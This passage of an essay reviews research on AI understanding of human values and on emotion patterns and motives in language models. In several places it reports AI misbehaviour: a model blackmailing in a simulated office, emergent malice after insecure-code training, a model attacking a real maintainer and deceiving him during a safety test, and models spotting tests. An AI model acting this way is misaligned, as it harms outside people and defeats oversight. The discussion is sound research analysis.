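| The emotion a situation causes | 78% | 60% |
| Two emotions that someone feels together or in turn | 85% | 67% |
| Helpful thoughts about one's own feelings at work | 86% | 56% |
| The best response to another person's feelings at work | 75% | 45% |

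The human scores come from earlier studies, mostly of students, that the test designers ran to validate their tests. Some of the students may not have tried very hard.

The designers also decided which answers were correct, in several cases using a psychological theory. In one item from the last test, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The options include listening until he is calmer, at the risk of arriving late, and cancelling the meeting to have a coffee with him. The answer scored as correct comes from a theory of conflict management, and kind people could easily disagree with that answer. A model trained on text about the theory has an advantage here that has little to do with understanding the colleague.

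The models could also have seen the questions before, since the full text of some of the tests is online. But they did best on the test about one's own feelings at work, and copyright restricts publication of that test. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests. When 467 people took these alongside the originals, the two sets were equally difficult overall, although the new version of one test was so easy that people got 93% right. Other participants compared the new scenarios with the old ones and judged very few to be similar. So the model had learned something more general than a list of answers.

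Most of these questions are about offices, friends and family, which people write about constantly. The patients with no sense of pain also did well on familiar cases and made mistakes only on the silent clips of accidents. Good scores on familiar cases count against the strict reading, at least if understanding means making correct judgements, but we would expect them under the reliability reading.

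### Reworded questions and other cultures

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder looked for weaknesses in models' moral judgement. In the first, 285 Americans and four models considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people.

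The models also tended to answer "no". A model might advise a user against reporting an employer, but also advise against keeping quiet if the user asked about that instead. People showed no such pattern. According to the abstract of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), both biases appeared again with everyday dilemmas from Reddit, which the researchers also put to 491 people.

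The fourth experiment suggests that chatbot training caused these failures, rather than the lack of any real concern about the outcome. The researchers compared three versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version trained only to predict text had neither bias, and neither did a version that other researchers had trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Only the version that its developers had trained to be a chatbot had both. If a lack of human drives had caused the biases, all three versions should have had them.

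Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences can't be upheld. A single questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of whether models understand morality.

Failures across cultures are more serious, because rewording the question doesn't remove them. *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study by Aliah Zewail and colleagues that used a survey of 90,802 people in 48 countries on six moral concerns, including care, equality, loyalty and purity. The researchers asked several models, including GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer. The models overestimated how much people in countries such as the United States and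 Australia cared about morality, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Asking in local languages such as Arabic and Urdu didn't correct these errors.

Nigerians and Australians have the same innate drives, so a lack of human drives would not explain why the models misjudged them in opposite directions. Differences in the amount and kind of text about each country explain it better. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, says the estimates may be more accurate for countries with a freer press. He also points out that people misjudge other groups in similar ways, as liberals and conservatives do with each other. The study did not test whether an Australian would guess Nigerians' answers more accurately than GPT-4o did. Because the survey was online, its Nigerian participants may also have been unusually educated or well connected.

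None of these studies tested an unfamiliar case, like the implant that occasionally speaks a private thought aloud. If McDowell is right, an outsider will go wrong on exactly such cases. There is some reason to expect this of models, which have given bizarre answers to altered versions of well-known riddles. But the models in these tests are all more than a year old and much weaker than current ones. Their successes are therefore stronger evidence than their failures, which newer models may no longer share.

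### Motives learned from human writing

Language models may have acquired something like human motives from their training text, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether an agent without human motives can understand human values. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a view that supports this objection. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

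According to the persona selection model, a language model first learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to simulate the people in the text. Suppose a story says that Linda has asked her friend David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story convincingly, the model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. Developers then train the model to answer as a helpful AI assistant. On this account, the later training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already simulate. Users then talk to that character, called the Assistant.

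If language models learn from people's writing how someone in their position would behave, that would explain some odd behaviour. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if panicking while it played Pokémon, and then played worse. It is hard to see why a developer would train a model to panic.

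The view also explains why models trained to write code with security flaws that nobody had asked for began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes a flawed program on request may just be helping to teach a class, so training on the unrequested flaws seems to have changed what sort of character the Assistant was.

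A model may predict embarrassment by simulating a character who gets embarrassed, much as simulation theorists think people do. If so, its success is poor evidence that an agent with nothing like human motives could succeed. But this wouldn't show that an agent needs innate human drives. A model that learned about fear from novels and internet forums has no innate fear and no reward signal for escaping danger, so it doesn't share human motivational architecture. If it needed a copy of human motives to understand people, it apparently acquired that copy from text.

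Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They describe an experiment in which a user's message says that a coin toss will decide whether the model has to do a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose when given a choice, or a harmful task, which it avoids. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It continued with the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Before its training as an assistant, the model had usually treated the two results as about equally likely. The result was part of the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside the Assistant's own turns.

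### Emotions inside the model

Researchers can look for a copy of human motives inside a model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and particular patterns in them often correspond to particular concepts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They recorded the activations for the stories and averaged them to find a pattern for each emotion. They could then measure that pattern in new text or strengthen it artificially, which is called steering.

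The patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they had taken some Tylenol, felt great and wanted help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the "terrified" pattern became much stronger just before the model's reply. The user sounded equally cheerful in both versions, so the pattern reflected the danger rather than the user's mood.

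The patterns also affect what the model does. The researchers asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model processed an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and strengthening "hostile" made it less likely. In a simulated office, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" raised this to 72%, and doing the reverse lowered it to zero.

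Other work has found similar effects. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the behaviour of models far smaller than Claude. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know how the model had been steered all agreed that its tone had shifted towards joy or anger as intended. However, steering towards anger mostly produced garbled swearing, so steering can make a model's output incoherent as well as change its tone.

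Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects functional emotions, meaning that the model behaves somewhat as a person with the emotion would. They don't claim that it feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even this name goes too far. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last until the danger passes. Goldenberg and Gross argue that the patterns in Claude influence its next words like any other information in the conversation, without reorganising how it processes everything else.

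Their argument is plausible, but they base it on how such models work in general, not on a measurement of Claude's attention under threat. They also object that Claude's patterns are too consistent, because brain activity during fear varies a lot between people and occasions. This objection is weaker, since the researchers found each pattern by averaging over about 1,200 stories, and an average will look consistent however much the individual cases vary.

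### Knowing about fear and having it

A novelist can know a lot about fear and use that knowledge to decide what a frightened character does next without being afraid. Some of Sofroniew and colleagues' results suggest that the model is in a similar position. It used the same patterns for the emotions of the Assistant, the user and invented characters. It had separate patterns for the emotions of the current speaker and of the other person in the conversation, but none that belonged only to the Assistant.

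The researchers also trained a classifier to find a lasting record of a character's feelings, one that would stay active even while the character talked about something else. The classifier did well on dialogues like those it was trained on, but the passages it picked out in ordinary documents had little to do with emotion. The model may have no lasting state of this kind, and may instead draw on the earlier text whenever a character's feelings become relevant.

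In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) proposes three conditions that a system would have to meet before its functional emotions could amount to an emotional character of its own. It would need something like a body to maintain, so that events could be good or bad for it. Its emotional episodes would have to add up to a history, and it would need a picture of itself that connected that history to lasting values. This standard is higher than a drive requires, since a newborn has hunger but hardly any history. The first condition matters most for drives, because hunger causes aversion only in a creature for which going without food is bad.

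A drive also changes what an agent wants, as the drive for approval did for the child in the fishing village. To show that a model had an equivalent of that drive, researchers would need evidence that it acquired new wants in this way, not just that it could describe how people do. The table applies this and the other tests to fear.

| Test | If the model only knows about fear | If it has an equivalent of fear | Result so far |
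|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the pattern for an emotion | It writes as a frightened character would | Its own choices change | Its choices change |
| Compare the Assistant with other characters | The same patterns serve all of them | The Assistant has a state of its own | The same patterns serve all of them |
| Change the subject while the danger remains | The pattern fades | The effects last | No lasting state found |
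| Examine its processing under threat | Nothing changes in general | Attention narrows and decisions speed up | Not measured directly |
| Let it learn in a new setting | It wants only what its training rewarded | It comes to want whatever keeps it safe | Not tested |

The first test is the least useful, although it has produced the most striking results. If a model is writing the part of the Assistant, making the Assistant more desperate will change the Assistant's choices whether or not the model has any drive. The last test would be the most useful. Developers reward models during training for answers that people prefer, which is a little like a drive for approval. But the training procedure supplies that reward, and these studies don't show that the emotion patterns also supply reward.

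Current evidence more strongly supports the claim that language models have copied human emotional *behaviour* than the claim that they have copied human drives. This weakens the objection that models succeed only because they have inherited our motives, but doesn't remove it, since simulation may require only imitating how a frightened person would behave.

### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

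An AI system can understand someone correctly and still treat them badly. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) distinguishes the accuracy of a model's inferences about people from its ability to act appropriately on those inferences. One of Street's examples is a failure of understanding, in which a user complains about their boss and the model wrongly concludes that the user wants it to send a resignation email. An incident in July 2026 seems to have been a failure to act appropriately despite an accurate understanding.

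The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project outside the test and used deception to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. But when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

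This resembles the prisoners high in psychopathy who could say what the avatar saw when asked, but otherwise took little notice of its view. The model could apparently make the right judgement when asked, but this did not mean that the judgement guided it during a task. The motivational reading predicts this sort of gap.

Other explanations are possible. The model may not have believed that the person was real, since developers often test models in invented situations presented as real. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much their conduct would improve outside a test. The institute had also switched off some of the model's safeguards for the exercise. And people with a full set of human drives often do things they would call wrong if asked, especially when absorbed in a task. Having the model state its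 judgement immediately before it acts would help narrow down the cause. If the attacks then stopped, the model had probably just not considered what it knew, as when the nurse who knew the music teacher's wishes forgot to close his door. If they continued, the model would be acting against a judgement it had just made.

The incident also shows why answers to moral questions are weak evidence of how a model will act. In Cheung, Maier and Lieder's experiments, models were more willing than people to recommend giving money away or helping a competitor, but these recommendations required no sacrifice from the models.

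### Training on reasons

If a model knows that an act is harmful but does it anyway, developers may be able to correct this through training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

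By contrast, training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's score on the test but not its results on separate audits. The model seems to have learned what to do in such cases without learning why. The persona selection model offers an explanation for why training on advice worked better. Someone who gives thoughtful advice about other people's dilemmas is probably decent, so training the model to give such advice would make the Assistant a more decent character. On that explanation, the developers relied on connections between advice and conduct that the model had already learned from human writing, and didn't have to give it any new drives.

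However, those connections are hard to predict. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four openly available models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Claude's constitution. They then measured how far each model acted on 66 values in thousands of scenarios where two values supported different actions. The similarity between two values' descriptions hardly predicted how training on one affected the other, with a correlation of 0.05 (where 1 would be perfect). Similarity between the models' internal activations when they applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, but still left most of the variation unexplained.

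So a model's behavior doesn't follow the meanings of moral words as closely as its answers might suggest. Training a model to have an admirable trait can even do harm. Liu and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give bad advice. A person who badly wants to be kind to a worried friend may also find it hard to say that the friend's conspiracy theory is false.

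Later experience at Anthropic has been less encouraging than *Teaching Claude Why*. Jack Lindsey, who worked on both the persona selection model and the emotion study, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier paper, in which Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some training carries over to different situations. A model trained on good reasons may therefore act on them in fictional dilemmas but ignore them during a long technical task. Researchers could test this by giving the advice-trained model a task like the one in the July incident, where nobody mentions ethics and the quickest way to finish would harm a stranger.

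## Giving an AI drives modelled on human ones

If an AI system can recognise that an act would hurt someone and still go ahead, its designers could try to give it a reason to care. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks they might base it on the innate drives that lead people to care about each other. He has in mind a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, which he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). He expects it to keep learning from reward throughout its life, as animals do. Its programmers would write the reward function, so in principle they could make people's happiness rewarding to it.

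### How an innate reward can attach to a learned concept

Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out more or less random and builds all of a person's concepts from experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits. Byrnes locates the drives in these circuits because they issue reward and punishment. In an AI, the reward function would do the steering system's job.

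A drive like hunger is fairly easy to explain on this picture, because signals about the body's need for food reach the steering system directly. Sympathy is much harder to explain. Suppose a woman hears from her brother that a friend of hers is in hospital and frightened. Her new knowledge is a pattern of activity in her cortex, which depends on her having learned a language and met the friend. Her genes can't wire that pattern to a punishment signal, because the pattern didn't exist when she was born. Learning can't make the connection unaided either, because a learning algorithm needs a signal that shows when it has got something right, and it's unclear where that signal would come from.

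Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and programmers would face it too. An AI that had built its own concepts would contain a vast number of unlabelled patterns. To reward it when a person was happy, programmers would first have to find the pattern that meant "this person is happy".

*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) works through an easier case. A gosling follows whatever conspicuous object it sees between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is nearly always its mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like. During those three hours, the detector trains a predictor to respond to the detailed appearance of whatever is in view, and then the training stops permanently. The predictor's output runs to a fixed place in the steering system, where an innate circuit can use it to reward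 the gosling for staying close. Byrnes offers this as an exercise, not an established finding. In his account of sympathy, a crude detector also trains a more discerning one, and the genes control when the training happens.

### From another person's pain to one's own

The proposed circuit starts with innate detectors for faces, voices, a human way of walking and other signs of people. Together they switch on a signal that Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific". A predictor learns what usually accompanies this signal, so the signal later comes on even when someone only thinks of an absent person. Similarly, people who fear the sight of a spider also feel uneasy when told one is behind them.

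The signal then turns attention, for a fraction of a second, towards the other person and away from the observer's own bodily feelings. The parts of the cortex that usually represent how the observer feels are briefly cut off from the observer's body, so they come to represent whatever feeling best fits the person in view, such as misery if that person looks miserable.

The steering system still has to recognise this pattern as misery. Byrnes thinks it can do so because another predictor has learned over years which patterns in the cortex go with which states of the observer's own body. This predictor responds to the pattern for misery as it would if the observer were miserable. Because the "thinking of a conspecific" signal is on, an innate circuit can treat the response as information about somebody else.

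This predictor learns only while the observer is attending to their own body. Byrnes argued in *Against empathy-by-default* that a learner which kept updating would soon stop responding to other people's feelings as if they were its own. The restriction addresses this problem because the predictor never updates while the observer is thinking about another person, so it never learns to tell that person's feelings from the observer's own.

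Two further quantities turn the other person's apparent feeling into reward. One is a scale from friend to enemy, which determines whether their pleasure is welcome. The other is the observer's arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes draws a diagram and gives no equation, but the simplest version would be

reward ≈ *f* × *a* × *p*

where *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, *a* is the observer's arousal, and *p* is the pleasure the other person seems to feel, or a negative number if they seem to be suffering. He doubts that arousal only multiplies the rest, since being overwhelmed can be unpleasant in itself.

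The circuit responds only to feelings. A visitor may know that the music teacher can see the car park from his bed, but the steering system doesn't use that fact. The learning system works out what other people see, know or believe. So on Byrnes's account, an agent without this circuit could still be excellent at the kind of mindreading that the ape experiments tested.

Byrnes is sure of the two systems and the grounding problem, but much less sure of the circuit, which he calls speculative and at best oversimplified. In a discussion of his *Social drives 2* (2025), he says scientists have not yet identified the neurons for the friend and enemy settings. Rats will free a trapped companion only if they feel friendly towards it, which fits the theory, but Byrnes concedes that a rat might do this just because it finds a happy squeak rewarding.

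People might also acquire some of their concern for others more simply, by learning to associate another person's joy with reward. The University of Southern California's Dornsife College reports an experiment in which participants came to care more about a person whose joy had regularly brought them a reward. They went on caring after the rewards stopped, although Byrnes expects desires to fade once they no longer predict reward. These participants already had the usual human drives, so the experiment can't show that such learning would work without them.

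### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, based on whether the other person counts as a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
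| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes explains why one circuit would produce both compassion and a wish for admiration. He says the circuit responds most strongly when someone looks you in the eye or comes over to speak to you, and they are nearly always thinking about you then. When a girl at a piano lesson glances up and sees her teacher smile, the smile shows pleasure at her playing. After many such occasions, she may feel some of the same reward when she only imagines the smile. Byrnes thinks pride and much of people's willingness to follow norms develop this way.

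Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, which gives people a reason to help. But they can also escape the unpleasantness by looking away, or by persuading themselves that the sufferer deserves it, hardly counts as a person or is really doing fine. A nurse who can't bear the music teacher's distress might find reasons to be on another ward. Byrnes finds it puzzling that anyone ever keeps paying attention to suffering. He thinks Approval Reward partly explains why they do, because people like to see themselves as compassionate.

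Sympathy Reward also doesn't depend on what people choose. By itself, it would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Byrnes expects that a very powerful AI with only this drive might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips. If such an AI had to decide about the music teacher's operation, it would choose the outcome that would leave him feeling best. It might go ahead with the operation even though it knew he would refuse.

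Approval Reward works against this, since most people disapprove of drugging their friends. Byrnes says this drive leads to honesty, respect for other people's preferences, and pride in both. The AI would need both drives, and he admits that their combined effect is harder to predict than the effect of either alone.

Readers have found behaviour that the four rewards don't easily explain. One reader of *Social drives 2* accepted that a wish for approval makes people keep norms, but doubted that it explains why they punish others for breaking them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take punishment as a sign that someone values honesty. Byrnes replied that the pattern could start with ordinary conflicts of interest. Two sisters who want different things for dinner, for example, may briefly come to see each other as enemies. People learn from such conflicts that others get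 angry at what they dislike. Getting angry at a liar then becomes a way to impress someone who cares about honesty.

A reader of *Social drives 1* asked why people feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier, whose pain should please them according to the theory. In the other discussion, Byrnes suggested that the same person can seem like a friend one moment and an enemy the next, depending on what one notices about them. That may well be true, but if people can switch between the two so quickly, almost any reaction is compatible with the theory, at least until someone can measure the neurons involved.

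### Recognising feelings without having them

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) is about how to build these drives into a machine. Byrnes assumes that some team has a powerful brain-like AGI that pursues reward with no concern for anyone, that other teams are at most a year or two behind, and that the programmers have asked him what code to write. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction, and offers his ideas as the least hopeless he has found.

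The AI first needs concepts of human emotions, with labels that the reward function can use. Byrnes considers three ways to get them. The AI could have human-like emotions itself and learn to recognise them in others, as people do. It could watch many videos of people and form its own concepts of their emotions. Programmers would then find and label those concepts using interpretability, the study of a trained system's internal workings. Or programmers could write the concepts by hand, but he thinks this hardly makes sense because most of what matters about an emotion is how it relates to everything else.

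He leans towards using interpretability, with programmers labelling the AI's concepts. This would in effect replace the predictor that a human brain trains on its own body. The emotion patterns found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that this is feasible in language models, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning after its concepts had been labelled.

The AI must also think about people's feelings when it meets them, and those thoughts must produce reward. The only way Byrnes can think of to achieve both is to copy how humans work. Designers would make paying attention to people rewarding for the AI. It would learn sympathy partly from video, and it would learn to want approval by talking with people who could be pleased or displeased with it.

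Byrnes has spent years arguing for brain-like motivation, yet he thinks an AI could probably recognise what people feel without feeling anything similar. He turns to human drives to make the AI care about those feelings. This fits the motivational reading and leaves the strict reading with little support. However, his only argument that concern requires human-like drives is that he can't think of another way to produce it, and somebody else might.

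He also has doubts about the first half. He suspects that one route by which people come to take pride in honesty may work only in an agent that feels human-like emotions. He also considers the danger that the AI might not grasp human values well enough, and answers that its human-like instincts should lead it to generalise in human-like ways. This answer is close to the reliability reading, but he offers it as a hope, without a test to support it.

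### Simulated agents that share food

Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man have used simple simulations to test the difference between recognising a need and caring about it. They based the first, in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, and the other, the partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, the possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes the partner's high. Whenever an agent with high energy goes a step without food, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

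The possessor learned by trial and error under four conditions. In the first, it cared only about its own energy. In the second, it could also observe its partner's energy. In the third, it couldn't observe its partner's energy, but its own motivation depended partly on it. The fourth combined the second and third, so the possessor could observe its partner's energy and was partly motivated by it. Yoshida and Man call observing the partner's state cognitive empathy, and the dependence affective empathy or coupling.

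Over 20 training runs per condition, possessors without coupling hardly ever learned to share, whether or not they could observe the partner. Coupled possessors kept both agents alive for long periods, up to a limit of 2,000 steps. Those that could observe the partner passed food mainly when the partner was low, while those that couldn't passed it very often, whether or not it was needed.

Two larger environments gave the same result. In one, the possessor fetched food from one end of a row of five squares and carried it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the other, both agents moved freely around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner brought it food.

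In all these cases, the program gave each agent its partner's true energy level. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) added versions of the food-sharing and five-square tasks in which the possessor had to infer its partner's energy. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same method to its partner's. Simulation theorists think people do much the same. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the five-square task. Where there are two figures, one is for when the possessor observed the partner's expression directly, and the other is for when it observed the decoded expression.

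| Condition | Possessor learned to read expressions | Possessor's reading left random |
|---|---|---|
| Observes only | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Observes and coupled | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

A partner in this task loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies at −1. If it starts at zero and isn't fed, it lasts about 333 steps. The possessors that only observed therefore seem to have let their partners starve. Surprisingly, coupled possessors kept their partners alive much longer than 333 steps even when they read expressions at random, though results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man can't fully explain this.

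### How far the reward settled the result

The simulations may seem to show that an agent has to share another's feelings before it will help. But the reward function had largely decided this in advance. An agent earns reward in proportion to how much its drive *D* falls in a step:

reward = β × (*D* before − *D* after)

where β is a constant. In the food-sharing task, *D* is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so a drop from high to low costs about 2.94 units (taking β as 1). Coupling adds half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own.

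When the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low, an uncoupled possessor that passes the food gains nothing and has a 10% chance of losing 2.94, an expected loss of 0.29. A coupled possessor gains half of 2.94, or 1.47, for the same risk. Only the coupled possessor therefore has a reason to share, even before any learning takes place. Yoshida and Man acknowledge this for the uncoupled case, noting that eating is always best for a possessor that cares only about its own energy.

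The reward function also rules out helping for selfish reasons. Agents earn reward only when their drive falls, so a well-fed agent gets no reward for staying well fed. It therefore loses nothing if its partner starves and the run ends, even in the field, where it might later need its partner to rescue it. An agent that earned a point for every step it survived would have a reason to keep its partner alive, and might learn to feed it just by observing when it needed food.

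The simulations compare agents that have a motive to help with agents that have none. They clearly illustrate the motivational reading's claim that information about another's need doesn't supply a motive, but they don't compare a human-like motive with any other kind. The coupling is a term in the reward function that refers to the partner, and a programmer could add one without mentioning empathy.

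Coupled agents, which cared about their partner, did best when they also understood their partner's expressions. But they learned to read these expressions from their own, which worked because the simulation gave both agents identical ones. An AI has no face that turns pale when it is frightened, so it would have to learn what human expressions mean in some other way, as in Byrnes's proposal to use interpretability to label the AI's concepts.

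### Making the machine vulnerable

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man and their colleagues make a stronger argument about real machines. They argue that most work on artificial empathy focuses on getting machines to recognise feelings or act as if they shared them, and so encourages sociopathic behaviour. Such a machine could read a person accurately and hurt them without hesitation. They propose making the machine vulnerable, so that it has a welfare of its own and can feel something of what happens to others.

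The first half of this argument fits the prisoners high in psychopathy who could take another's perspective when asked. But people with psychopathy also want money, status and excitement, and they hurt others partly to get them. A machine without affective empathy need not want anything for itself. It could be indifferent to people, and its actions would then depend on the task somebody gave it. Such a machine may still be dangerous, as the July 2026 attack on a real software project suggests, but not because it is selfish.

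The remedy could also create the selfishness it is supposed to prevent. In the simulations, the coupled possessor gave its partner's need half the weight of its own. When both were low, it gained 2.94 by eating and 1.47 by sharing, so it ate first. A machine that has to keep itself in working order would likewise have some reason to resist being switched off. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose principles for safe AI recommend the opposite, a machine with no innate desire to protect itself. Byrnes's version avoids some of this problem, because an AI can find people's pleasure rewarding without having a body that might break down.

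### Starting from mammals

Sarma and Hay take a broader view of which drives matter. They propose that human values come from values that all mammals share, human cognition, and thousands of years of culture. For the first, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems that all mammals have, mostly in evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain. These are seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief (which separation from a carer sets off in the young), and play.

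Sarma and Hay hope that conflicts between people's values are often shallower than they look. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, the first may like spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. An AI that knew the basic mammalian values might find such solutions where people see only a clash of cultures. It might also avoid mistakes like serving the family pet for dinner because it is nutritious, as a household robot does in one imagined case.

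Sarma and Hay's proposal can be read in two ways. They mostly present mammalian values as a starting guess for an AI that then infers people's values from their behaviour. An AI could use this guess without having any of the drives, which would be a form of neutral modelling. But they also imagine an AI "constructed around a core mammalian goal structure", which it refines by studying all of human literature and film. That AI would apparently have the drives itself.

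The list seems useful as a starting guess about human values. An AI could use it to keep in mind that people grieve when they lose someone and need to play, and knowing that people feel rage helps anyone who has to deal with them. The list is less appealing as a set of drives for the AI itself. Sarma and Hay don't say which of the seven they would leave out, and an AI with all of them could become enraged.

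Even a selection of the kinder drives might leave out what designers most want, a readiness to help others unprompted. Chimpanzees have all seven systems and seldom do anything for others unprompted. Sarma and Hay would reply that cognition and culture supply what is missing in humans. But marmosets give food away more readily than chimpanzees do, though they have much smaller brains and presumably less culture. Some of what makes an animal generous must therefore come from drives particular to its species, which a list of drives common to all mammals leaves out.

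### Which drives to leave out

Byrnes wants to copy only part of human nature. In his *Notes*, he rejects teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking, and proposes leaving out the enemy half of the circuit by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". He thinks an AI without spite could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

But removing spite may have a drawback. If an AI uses its own feelings to recognise other people's, leaving out a major emotion could make it worse at recognising that emotion. Byrnes considers giving the AI a very low level of spite, perhaps only during training, or using interpretability to find the concept of spite. So, as with neutral modelling, designers who give an AI brain-like motivation without the worst human drives still need it to understand feelings it doesn't have. Evidence from people who have never felt pain is somewhat encouraging,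 though mainly for familiar cases.

Spite may also be useful. In his reply about the sisters and their dinner, Byrnes traced the punishment of wrongdoers to the enemy setting. An AI without that setting might keep its own promises but not care when others broke theirs. That indifference could be a drawback if the AI acted as a judge, though it could improve a hospital assistant.

Getting rid of spite would not make the remaining drives safe. An AI that wanted people to admire it could do honest work for them, or it could manipulate them into admiring it. Sympathy can also be misdirected. The innate human detectors respond to faces and voices, and they miss some beings that can suffer while responding to some things that can't. For example, people have felt tender towards teddy bears while being indifferent to slaves. An AI with similar detectors might care more about a talking doll than about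 the music teacher, who can't speak and may hardly be able to move his face. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people in particular, so animals would benefit indirectly, through people's concern for them.

Nobody yet understands these drives well enough to adjust them with confidence. Byrnes says there is no detailed working model of human emotions and moods, and he doesn't expect one soon. He guesses that a complete map of the connections in a human brain might make such a model possible, after much more work.

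### Drives shaped among equals

Human social drives evolved among individuals who needed one another. An AI much more powerful than any human might have no such need, and it's unclear whether the same drives would keep it decent.

*Notes on technical alignment* presents this debate as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own experience that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and ashamed. He imagines this because he might be found out. The pessimist argues that a sufficiently capable AI could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, so nothing would deter it from lying. The optimist replies that people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon hero, who will never catch them. And Byrnes doesn't mind annoying people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident that he is right. He is afraid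 of failing to be the honest person he takes himself to be.

Byrnes concludes that some motives of this sort can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way. Parental care gives his view some support. Parents have almost complete power over a newborn, which cannot shame them or return their help, and most look after it anyway. But natural selection favoured care for one's own children in particular, and it is doubtful how far that drive extends to strangers, let alone to another kind of being.

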